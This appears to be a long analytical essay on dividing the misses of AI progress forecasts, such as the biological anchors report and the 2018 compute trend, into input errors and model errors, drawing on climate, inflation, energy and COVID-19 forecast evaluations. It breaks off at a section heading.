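# Separating wrong input assumptions from wrong models in failed AI progress forecasts

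## What are the inputs and what is the model in an AI forecast?

Many forecasts of when AI will reach a new capability combine a claim about how fast the resources behind AI will grow with a claim about what those resources will make possible. The best-known example is the biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released as a draft in 2020. Cotra wanted to estimate the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a podcast interview with Filan (2021), she defined this more exactly as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. According to *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks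 trends in AI, the calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

That date now looks late to many forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, would exist before 2100. If it does, the median date was still 2050. Since 2050 has not come, the "miss" is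 for now a gap between an old forecast and what many well-informed people expect today.

People disagree about whether the forecast failed and, if so, why. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, mainly blames Cotra's assumption that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured rate was nearer 200%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the report, rejects the whole approach, and in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* he calls estimates of this type "facially absurd and wrong". A commenter in the same discussion thinks nothing has failed yet, because transformative AI is a very demanding standard and a median near 2050 is still reasonable for it. When Cotra announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the input parameters "aren't pinned down well" and that most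 of her effort had gone into the structure. Choosing between these diagnoses requires separating the numbers that go into a forecast from the reasoning that turns them into a date.

### The inputs

An input is a quantity that drives AI progress and that we can measure without looking at what AI can do, such as dollars spent, chips bought or words of text processed.

Most inputs belong to a training run. A present-day AI system is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During a training run, computers feed the network examples, check its outputs and adjust the parameters to reduce the error, many times over. Researchers count the arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that they need shorthand: 1e24 FLOP means 10^24, a one followed by 24 zeros. GPT-3, the most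 advanced language model of 2020, took about 1e23. Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude. (FLOP per second, a measure of how fast a chip works, is a different quantity.)

The compute a developer can put into a run equals spending multiplied by price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. A $10 million run at 1e17 FLOP per dollar comes to 1e24 FLOP. Either factor can grow without the other, since spending depends on companies' budgets and expectations, while price-performance depends on the chip industry.

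Training data, the text or other material from which the network learns, is also an input, but forecasters often leave it out. Cotra forecasts when the compute for a transformative model will become affordable, and she told Filan that a shortage of data or suitable training environments could delay such a model past that date. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which extended her framework, also omits data. A forecaster who leaves data out assumes that there will be enough of it or that its supply will keep pace with compute. If that assumption turns out to be false, the error is in the forecast's model, because the forecast had no input for data.

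### Better algorithms and effective compute

Developers also find methods that need less compute to reach a fixed level of capability, which is called algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes this as growth in effective compute, which doubles every 12 months if each year's methods reach the same performance with half the compute of the year before. The paper estimates that effective compute for image recognition doubled about every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a doubling time of 8.4 months for language models (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or growth of roughly 2.7 times a year.

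Effective compute combines the two sources of growth. It is the training compute of a run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. The evaluation group METR works a small case in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*: if a later system uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Put another way, the developer of the earlier system would have needed four times the compute to match the later one with the old algorithms. Davidson writes the whole thing as a product:

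effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude, add together. If algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude in a year, price-performance by 0.2 and spending by 0.3, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude, or tenfold.

Algorithmic progress does not fit the definition of an input well. Researchers can measure it only by comparing what systems can do, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain may result from growing compute. Most forecasters still project it alongside spending and chip prices.

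### The mapping

The other part of a forecast is the mapping, which is whatever the forecaster uses to infer a capability, or the date of a milestone, from given inputs. People often call it the model.

Scaling laws supply some of the evidence for a mapping. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's error to its number of parameters and the compute and data used to train it. For a language model, the error usually measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Epoch AI lists scaling laws among its reasons for treating compute as the main bottleneck, because they suggest predictable returns to larger runs. But a scaling law only predicts error. The forecaster still has to decide how low the error must go, or how much compute it takes, before a system can run a laboratory or speed up the world economy, and there is much less evidence for that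 step. Cotra based that step on an analogy with the human brain.

Two forecasters can agree on the inputs and still give dates decades apart because their mappings differ. Cotra told Filan that earlier writers such as Ray Kurzweil expected AGI once a computer as powerful as the brain became cheap, perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates fell roughly between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early because such a computer is of little use without the right program. Her mapping added the cost of finding that program through training.

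### Bare dates, conditional forecasts and input-driven forecasts

Many published forecasts are bare dates, meaning a year, perhaps with a probability, but no visible inputs or calculation that a reader could examine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion, collects several. As of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by 2033. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds by 2047 of AI that could do every task better or more cheaply than people. The respondents may well have had views about future spending or chip prices, but their forecasts don't include them, so if a forecast fails, nobody can tell which view was wrong.

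A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds. In METR's pilot survey, eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general questions, estimated the chance that AI progress would run three times faster for some two-year period before 2029. Without any condition, the median estimates were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, they gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. The condition here is a test result, but it can also be an input ("if spending triples every year") or a policy. Forecast dates that look unconditional sometimes have a condition too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

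An input-driven forecast is a date that the forecaster computes from projected inputs. It contains a conditional forecast, such as that if effective compute grows at a certain rate, the milestone will come in a certain year. The forecaster then projects that the inputs will grow at that rate, which makes the forecast unconditional. Biological anchors and Davidson's model both have this form.

Cotra argued to Filan for forecasting from inputs, rather than extending the record of what AI can do, because nobody agrees on a scale for capability. One person observes that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and concludes that the rest will take a thousand years. Another observes that AI has mastered vision and language and concludes that putting them together will take only a few years. Compute has a unit, but forecasters still disagree about how it maps to capability, and that disagreement is easier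 to overlook than one about capability itself.

### The simplest input-driven model

The simplest model of this kind compares a growing quantity, A(t), with a fixed one, R. A(t) is the effective compute available for the largest training run in year t. R is the compute requirement, which is the training compute the milestone would need with a base year's algorithms. The model predicts that the milestone arrives when A(t) reaches R.

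Suppose that A grows by the same factor g every year from 2020:

A(t) = A(2020) × g^(t − 2020)

Setting A(t) equal to R and taking logarithms gives the arrival date:

t = 2020 + log(R / A(2020)) / log(g)

The wait is therefore the distance to the requirement, in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude covered each year.

Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Let A be 1e24 FLOP in 2020 and let R be 1e30, so that six orders of magnitude separate them. Growth of 4x a year covers about 0.6 of an order of magnitude annually, and the milestone arrives after ten years, in 2030. Growth of 10x covers a full order, and it arrives in 2026. Raising the requirement a thousandfold, to 1e33, puts both dates back:

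| Growth in effective compute | R = 1e30 | R = 1e33 |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 2030 | 2035 |
| 10x a year | 2026 | 2029 |

The growth rates are realistic, although the example is not. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that frontier training runs have grown by a factor of about 4 to 5 a year over the past decade. John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in *Takeoff speeds update*, estimates that effective compute, which includes the effect of better algorithms, grows by a factor of about 12 a year.

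An error in R shifts the date by a fixed amount for each order of magnitude: about 1.7 years at 4x annual growth and one year at 10x. An error in the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally, so it shifts the date more when the milestone is further away. Both errors matter in practice. Cotra's estimates of the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, and growth of 4x a year would take more than 36 years to cover that range. She therefore used a probability distribution over R and produced a probability for each year. Serious models also let the growth rate vary over time, since spending on a single run cannot multiply forever.

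All of this assumes that R exists. Open Philanthropy's report explicitly assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, and that later algorithms only reduce that amount. If the milestone needs an idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, A(t) can grow arbitrarily fast without reaching the milestone.

Forecasters still use the same structure but set the requirement in other ways. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. They have based this estimate on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, without reference to the brain.

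### Why the division matters

A wrong input is relatively easy to correct. Spending and chip prices are recorded, so a few years later someone can replace the projections with the real figures and rerun the same model. Crox did something close to this with Davidson's model, which originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Newer growth rates for compute and algorithms moved the date to late 2034. Crox also tried lowering the compute requirement, based on a rough judgement of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. That change alone gave 2032, and both changes together gave late 2028. Only the lower requirement departs from Davidson's view of what AGI takes, and anyone who doubts the judgement behind it can reject it and still accept the new growth rates.

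A wrong mapping gives misleading forecasts whatever its inputs. In the invented example, if effective compute actually grows 10x a year and the milestone requires 1e33 FLOP, the milestone arrives in 2029. A forecaster who assumed 4x growth and a requirement of 1e30 FLOP would have predicted 2030 and looked very accurate. With the true growth rate, the same forecaster would have predicted 2026, three years too early. The original date was nearly right only because the assumed growth rate and requirement were both too low.

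## How is a missed forecast divided between inputs and model?

To divide a miss, an evaluator keeps the old model exactly as it was, replaces the assumed inputs with those that occurred, and calculates the forecast again. This calculation is a re-run. It splits the miss in two:

forecast − outcome = [model with assumed inputs − model with real inputs] + [model with real inputs − outcome]

The original forecast is the model's output with the assumed inputs, and the re-run is its output with the correct ones. The difference between the original forecast and the re-run is the input error. The difference between the re-run and the outcome is the model error, since correcting the inputs did not remove it. The two errors always sum to the total error because the re-run is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out.

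In the invented example above, a forecaster started from 1e24 FLOP of effective compute in 2020, assumed growth of 4x a year and a requirement of 1e30 FLOP, and predicted 2030. Suppose effective compute actually grows 10x a year and the milestone needs only 1e28 FLOP. The milestone then arrives in 2024, six years before the forecast date. Re-running the forecast with 10x growth and the original requirement gives 2026. The input error is therefore four years (2030 minus 2026), and the model error is two years (2026 minus 2024).

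The two errors can also have opposite signs. In the earlier case where the milestone required 1e33 FLOP and arrived in 2029, the input error is plus four years and the model error is minus three. These compensating errors leave a visible miss of only one year.

### Why the order matters

An evaluator could just as well correct the model first. If the milestone arrives in 2024, lowering the requirement to 1e28 FLOP while leaving growth at 4x moves the forecast from 2030 to the middle of 2026, so the requirement accounts for about 3.3 years of the error. Correcting the growth rate then moves the date to 2024, so the inputs account for only 2.6 years.

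| Years of the miss due to | Inputs | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs corrected first | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Requirement corrected first | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Average of both orders | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The forecaster's requirement was two orders of magnitude too high. Effective compute takes 3.3 years to grow by that much at the assumed rate and two years at the real rate. The 1.3-year difference exists only because both assumptions were wrong, and it is attributed to whichever error the evaluator corrects first.

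The usual way to settle this is to average over the possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each member's share, called the Shapley value, is the average amount that member adds across every order in which the group could form. In the example, the rule attributes 3.3 years of the miss to the inputs and 2.7 to the model. The shares always add up to the whole miss and don't depend on which error is considered first. But the number of orders grows quickly with the number of assumptions, and a forecast with separate assumptions about spending, chip prices, algorithms and the compute requirement has 24 possible orders.

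The average is still a convention, because nothing in the data justifies splitting the shared 1.3 years equally. An evaluator could just as reasonably report them on a separate line. Working in ratios avoids the problem in this simple model. The forecaster expected a wait of ten years and the real wait was four, so the forecast wait was 2.5 times as long as the real one. The low growth rate multiplied the forecast wait by 1.66 and the high requirement multiplied it by 1.5, and the order doesn't affect these factors. On a logarithmic scale, the inputs account for about 56% of the miss, almost the same as their Shapley share.

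Economists met the same difficulty when they began to trace the errors of large models of the US economy. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974) showed in *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error* that the shares add up exactly in a linear model, where each error has a separate effect. A nonlinear model adds terms for the interaction between errors. Haitovsky and colleagues ignored these terms because they judged them too small to matter. That is reasonable when the assumed values are close to the real ones, but less safe for AI, where an assumed input can be wrong by orders of magnitude. In the example above, the interaction makes up more than a fifth of the miss.

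Evaluators nearly always correct the inputs first, because the real inputs are on record and the true requirement is not. When both errors push the date in the same direction, as in the table, this order attributes less of the miss to the model than correcting the model first would.

### Climate projections

The fullest practical case comes from climate science. A climate model calculates how much the Earth warms in response to greenhouse gases and other influences, but it cannot predict how much gas people will emit, so a temperature projection also needs an assumption about emissions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures measured after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest.

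The input in the analysis is forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases, soot and similar agents cause, measured in watts per square metre. Eight of the 17 projections assumed clearly faster or slower growth in forcing than actually occurred.

Hausfather and colleagues did not re-run the old models. They took a shortcut, which was to divide warming by forcing, both in each projection and in the observations:

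implied TCR = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

TCR, the transient climate response, is roughly the warming that has occurred by the time carbon dioxide in the air has doubled. The 3.7 is the forcing from such a doubling, in watts per square metre, so the result is in degrees per doubling. If a model has the right physics but receives twice the real growth in forcing, it will project about twice the real warming, but its implied TCR will still be right. The calculation covers only forcing from human activity, because temperatures lag behind the sudden change in forcing from a volcanic eruption.

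A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Of the 17 projections, 10 passed this test on temperature alone and 14 passed on implied TCR. Five projections that failed on temperature passed on implied TCR, and one did the reverse.

The best known of the five is Scenario B, which the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. Hansen considered it the most plausible of his three scenarios, but it overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases) than there turned out to be. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so a model error of roughly 21% remains after correcting for forcing. On a logarithmic scale, the inputs explain a little more than half of the overshoot.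 Hausfather and colleagues count the scenario as consistent with observations because the uncertainty in the observations covers the remaining error.

An evaluator who checks only the most prominent input can mistake an input error for a model error. Hansen's Scenarios A and B had carbon dioxide about right, but total forcing grew 97% too fast in Scenario A and 27% too fast in Scenario B, so the other gases mattered a great deal. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argued that those gases mattered much less than carbon dioxide, that either scenario could therefore be fairly compared with the temperature record, and that Hansen's forecasts simply "ran hot".

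The correction did not help every projection. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each one a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement with observations and 0 means no better than predicting no change:

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on implied TCR |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First UN climate panel (IPCC) report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
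| Manabe 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Average of all projections | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Correcting for wrong inputs did not change the average. Some models did better after the correction, and others did worse because input errors had been offsetting the models' own errors.

Several models from the 1970s belong to the latter group. They were too sensitive because they treated the atmosphere as adjusting to new forcing at once, when in reality the oceans absorb heat and delay the warming. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, so the total forcing was too low. The errors cancelled, and the projected temperatures came out close to the real ones. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, Gavin Schmidt (2019), who co-wrote the evaluation, explains that the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell's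 1970 projection predicted the temperature rise quite accurately with a sensitivity that was too large and a forcing that was too small. On temperature alone, it was the second most accurate of all the projections.

These models also show that the border between input and model depends on how the evaluator defines the input. Hausfather and colleagues treat total forcing as the input, so a missing gas counts as an input error. Someone who took carbon dioxide as the input would call the same omission a model error, just as leaving training data out of an AI forecast is a model error. Either definition works if the evaluator uses it throughout.

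Rasool and Schneider made a clear model error in 1971, when they projected far too little warming. Their projection was wrong on both temperature and implied transient climate response (TCR). According to Schmidt, they had left out two physical effects, one in the stratosphere and one involving water vapour. Schneider identified the problem in 1975, and a new calculation in 1981 was much more accurate.

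The shortcut fails for Hansen's Scenario C, which assumed drastic cuts in emissions, with forcing roughly constant after 2000. Temperatures in the model kept rising after that, because oceans respond slowly to earlier forcing. Dividing this warming by almost no additional forcing gives an implied TCR that is too high, so Scenario C fails the test even though it comes from the same model as Scenarios A and B, which pass. Re-running the 1988 model with the observed forcing would avoid the problem, because the model would calculate the delay. The ratio is a good substitute for a re-run only while the input grows fairly steadily and the outcome keeps pace with it.

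### Is the climate result a statistical artefact?

The economist Ross McKitrick accepts that past emissions scenarios were too high but denies that correcting for this vindicates the models. His main objection is to the regression of temperature on forcing. In his tests, temperatures fluctuated around a steady trend, while forcing was nonstationary, meaning that shocks to it persisted and it did not return to a fixed trend. Regressing one kind of series on the other can make estimates look far more precise than they are. McKitrick therefore repeated the calculation for the projections from 1988 onwards, using year-to-year changes instead of levels. The confidence intervals for the observed TCR widened to include zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. Model and observations still agreed, but in his view the agreement meant little because the data covered too short a period to estimate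 the TCR at all.

His own method has a serious weakness, which he partly concedes when he says that taking yearly changes "wipes out a lot of information in the data". Forcing rises slowly, and in any single year El Niño or a volcanic eruption can move temperatures much more than the additional greenhouse gas does. Yearly changes would therefore give wide intervals even if forcing caused all of the long-term warming. With only 30 years of data, statistical tests also have little power to tell a nonstationary series from a trending one. A spurious result is most likely when two series merely happen to rise together, but the link between forcing and temperature rests on well-understood physics.

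The objection weakens the count of 14 out of 17. A projection can be consistent because it is accurate or because the evidence is too weak to reject it, and some of the intervals in the original analysis are very wide. For the IPCC's 2001 report, the interval for the skill score on implied TCR runs from −0.13 to 0.98.

The central estimates are better evidence because they do not depend on how wide the confidence intervals are. Scenario A overestimated forcing by 97%, the 1990 IPCC report by 55% and Scenario B by 27%. Dividing by forcing removed more than half of the error in each case. The distance from a perfect skill score fell from 0.62 to 0.19 for Scenario A, from 0.37 to 0.14 for the IPCC report and from 0.52 to 0.21 for Scenario B. However, these results come from only two independent sources, because Scenarios A and B share a model.

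McKitrick makes another argument that matters more for forecasting in general. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early 1990s, which steepened the observed trend from 1988. When he removes the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the trend in one temperature record falls from 0.20 to 0.15 degrees per decade. Scenario B had a trend of 0.28. Corrected for its 27% excess in forcing, that is about 10% above the unadjusted observed trend and about 47% above the adjusted one. The estimated model error therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator treats volcanic eruptions and El Niño. The adjustment is not quite fair to Hansen, because McKitrick adjusted only the observations, although Hansen had included hypothetical eruptions in Scenarios B and C. Even so, the identity has no separate term for chance, so luck in the outcome counts as model error unless the evaluator estimates its size.

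### Economic forecasts

Economists can often rerun a forecast properly because their institutions keep the old models. Haitovsky and colleagues distinguish an *ex ante* forecast, which uses the forecaster's guesses about outside variables such as tax revenue and government spending, from an *ex post* forecast, which uses the actual values. The difference between the two is the input error. They also separate out the error from manual adjustments, which the simple identity counts as model error. Forecasters often adjust an equation by hand when they distrust its result, so if the adjusted forecast fails, the unadjusted equation may have been more accurate.

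Central banks used this method after the inflation of 2021 and 2022. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) calculates what the Bank would have forecast if it had known about some of the later shocks. Energy prices, which rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, accounted for about half of the error at the peak. Other global factors explained most of the rest. Interest rates rose further than the Bank had assumed, an input error that worked in the opposite direction by holding inflation down.

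After 2022, the Bank's medium-term forecasts of inflation and wage growth were repeatedly too low, and wrong inputs could not explain the errors. Its staff suspect that high inflation led to higher wage settlements, which raised prices again, and that companies and workers may have changed how they set prices and wages. Failing to capture either effect would be a fault in the model.

The euro area had a similar experience. *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections of Eurosystem and ECB staff?*, by Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, attributes about three-quarters of the errors in 2021 and early 2022 to wrong assumptions, above all about energy prices. The European Central Bank (ECB) later reported that energy price assumptions still accounted for a significant but declining share of the errors.

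Hillard Huntington's 1994 study of oil price forecasts found the same sequence. Economic models from 1980 had overestimated the oil price of 1990 by a factor of two or three. Huntington traced the errors of the early 1980s mainly to inputs, such as forecasts of economic growth and of oil supply from outside the OPEC cartel. He attributed the errors of the late 1980s mainly to the models, in which consumers responded too weakly to high prices. A plausible explanation is that a price shock has an immediate effect, while the error from leaving out a reaction by workers or consumers takes years to show. Whatever the cause, the division between inputs and model can change with the length of the forecast, so a model that looks sound after two years may have errors that only show after ten.

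The Bank of England now routinely separates forecast errors that come from inputs from those that come from the model. *Learning from forecast errors* (2026), by Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, describes the methods the Bank's staff developed after a review by Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Bernanke had recommended that staff look especially for errors that did not come from surprises in the standard inputs, because those are the errors that can help them improve the model.

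### Energy demand

Compensating errors can persist for decades. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) examined the annual projections of US energy use made since 1982 by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The projections look accurate, with an average error of about 2% for periods of up to nine years and about 4% for 10 to 13 years.

Energy use equals gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP. For periods of ten years or more, projected GDP was too high by more than 15% and projected energy intensity was too low by more than 15%. Because 1.15 times 0.85 is about 0.98, two opposite errors of 15% would leave the total only 2% off. O'Neill and Desai conclude that improving only the GDP projections or only the intensity projections would make the energy use forecasts less accurate.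 They also found no sign that the projections had improved since 1982, even though the EIA had since introduced a new model.

GDP was mostly an input, since the EIA started from an outside consulting firm's forecast, while intensity came from the EIA's own model. Treating the GDP error as the input error and the intensity error as the model error is only approximately right. The model's projection of intensity partly depended on the GDP forecast, so re-running it with the correct GDP would have changed intensity too. One possible reason the projected intensity was too low is that the projected energy prices were too high, which would have reduced energy use in the model. To the extent that those prices came from outside, they were another wrong input. The error that remains after a correction therefore combines the model's error with that of every input the evaluator has not corrected.

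O'Neill and Desai could not re-run the old model with better data, so they estimated some components of the error by simpler methods. They separated the error in each projection's starting figure from the error in its trend. Unlike the climate comparison, their analysis also estimated the effect of chance separately. Ordinary yearly fluctuations in energy use alone accounted for errors of about 1%, which no model of long-term trends could have avoided.

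They also cite Hans Landsberg, who looked back in 1985 at an energy projection he had helped make in 1963. Where the projection was accurate, it was almost always because large errors in its components had offset each other. "Nor can you bank on offsetting errors," Landsberg warned, since errors can also add up.

### Epidemics

During the COVID-19 pandemic, modellers tried to separate inputs from models before the outcome was known. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths for up to a year ahead. In nearly every round, the hub specified four scenarios. These combined two assumptions about one uncertain factor, such as how many people would accept a vaccine, with two about another, such as how easily a new variant would spread. Each projection was thus a conditional forecast of what would happen if its scenario's assumptions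 held.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated 14 rounds of projections. They did not re-run the models either, but judged them only where the assumed inputs had turned out to be close to reality. For each round, they picked the scenario or scenarios nearest to the real vaccination rates and variants, and dropped all the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant. In the affected rounds, such variants arrived after 22 weeks on average. They kept only 31% of the projections, counting each week of each scenario separately.

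Model error remained in the surviving weeks. The hub combined the teams' results into one projection with a range that should have contained the real number 95% of the time. For cases, it did so 79% of the time, and the typical individual team's range did so only about 40% of the time. The worst failure came in the summer of 2021, when the combined projections missed the timing and size of the Delta variant's wave, even though the scenarios had covered Delta's real transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than the teams expected, that Delta differed from earlier variants in other ways, and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low.

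If the models had been sound, the scenarios closest to reality should have given the most accurate projections, and they did in 57% of the comparisons. In the other 43%, projections from a less realistic scenario or a period with invalid assumptions were more accurate, which Howerton and colleagues take as a sign that the hub was sometimes "right" for the wrong reasons. Part of this may be chance, since the scenarios in some rounds differed little in accuracy.

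Selecting realistic scenarios is easier than re-running 13 models, but it discards most of the evidence and still leaves some input error, because even the closest scenario does not match reality exactly. Howerton and colleagues suggest that re-running the models with the observed inputs might be a better test.

### What the method needs

A re-run requires a model that someone other than the forecaster can operate, ideally one published as equations or code. A forecast that gives only a date can't be re-run, and a verbal argument leaves the evaluator too much room to decide afterwards what it implied. The re-run also needs the original version of the model, because a later, improved version can't show how the original would have performed.

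The forecaster must also have recorded the inputs. Hausfather and colleagues could include an early climate paper only if it gave future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and for some models they had to read the forcing off printed graphs. O'Neill and Desai could not obtain the consulting firm's original GDP forecasts, so they could not tell whether the firm had been too optimistic or the EIA's model had raised the firm's figures. They thought the firm was the more likely source of the error.

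Then someone has to measure the real inputs in the same units and with the same definitions as the assumed ones, which is difficult. The COVID-19 scenarios contained 28 assumptions about uncertain factors, and Howerton and colleagues could check only 19 of them. For example, they found no adequate data on how strictly people had followed rules on masks and distancing. Even the real forcing of the climate is an estimate with a considerable range, and any error in it wrongly attributes part of the miss to the inputs or to the model.

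Finally, an evaluator has to wait for the outcome to calculate the model error, but not the input error, which is the difference between two results of the same model. For biological anchors, an evaluator can already calculate how far the real inputs move the forecast date, but cannot calculate the model error until transformative AI arrives.

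## How wrong were the forecasts of compute, spending and data?

The best-known forecasts of compute, spending and training data date from 2018 to 2022, and by late 2026 enough time has passed to score them. Several were off by a factor of ten or more, some too high and others too low.

### Tenfold growth a year

Much of the later argument starts from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a short analysis published in May 2018. OpenAI estimated how much compute had gone into well-known AI systems since 2012. AlexNet, an image classifier, trained for less than a week on two consumer graphics cards. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, used 300,000 times as much compute. Over the period, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

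OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this trend would soon stop, though it did not quite forecast that it would continue. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and researchers kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel. The hardware for the largest training runs still cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

The tenfold yearly growth did not last. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6e23 FLOP in 2017. At that rate of growth, the largest run would have used more than 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2020, about three orders of magnitude more than GPT-3, and nearly 1e31 by the middle of 2025. The largest run that Epoch AI gives an estimate for is xAI's Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5e26 FLOP, so the extrapolation was nearly 20,000 times too high by then. Companies seldom disclose these figures, and someone has probably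 completed a larger run since.

Compute still grew very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from November, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months. Over eight years, tenfold yearly growth, roughly a 3.4-month doubling time, multiplies compute by 100 million, while fivefold growth multiplies it by about 400,000. The dashboard also shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys rising 1.49-fold. Together, these imply 5.2-fold yearly growth in compute, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for about three quarters of that growth.

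The 2018 trend was a poor guide partly because it started from so little compute. Going from two graphics cards to a large cluster costs little at first, and the field could only do it once. The trend's last data point also matters, because AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than most other systems of its time. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, the record for training compute grew by slightly less than threefold a year.

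### Arguments that growth had to slow

Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford such growth. Compute was growing tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every four to 12 years. On Carey's figures, the cost of the largest experiment therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in the conversion makes these times 7–9% too long, which does not affect the argument.) He started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and set two ceilings:

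- $20 billion for a private company, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google
- $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak

Costs would reach the limit of private spending in about four years and of government spending in five or six. If specialised chips made compute another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey concluded that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to ten more years, and he stressed that it might stop sooner. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had predicted to a committee of the US House of Representatives that it would continue for another five years, which was bold by Carey's reckoning.

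Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended OpenAI's compute trend. It projected that if the price of compute stayed constant, the cost of one model on that trend would exceed US GDP in June 2026. Doubling the compute that a dollar buys every four years would delay this only to November 2026, and doubling it every two years to May 2027.

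Chips would run short even earlier. Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would have needed every chip in every data centre for three years. The trend rose so fast that a tenfold error in their supply estimate would have moved that date by only a year.

Both papers were right that the trend would break. It had already broken before the second one appeared, and Lohn and Musser noticed that GPT-3 fell below the trend line. But the limits calculated in the papers did not cause the break. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, thousands of times less than Carey's ceiling on private spending, and used a tiny fraction of the world's chips.

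Lohn and Musser's arithmetic ruled out compute growing tenfold a year beyond the mid-2020s, but not twofold or fivefold a year. They expected compute growth to slow gradually, and thought that progress would come to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on "massive increases in compute usage". The second expectation has been wrong so far. They estimated that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would need about 4e25 FLOP and cost $200 million. Grok 4 used more than ten times that much compute.

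### The superforecasters' $35 million

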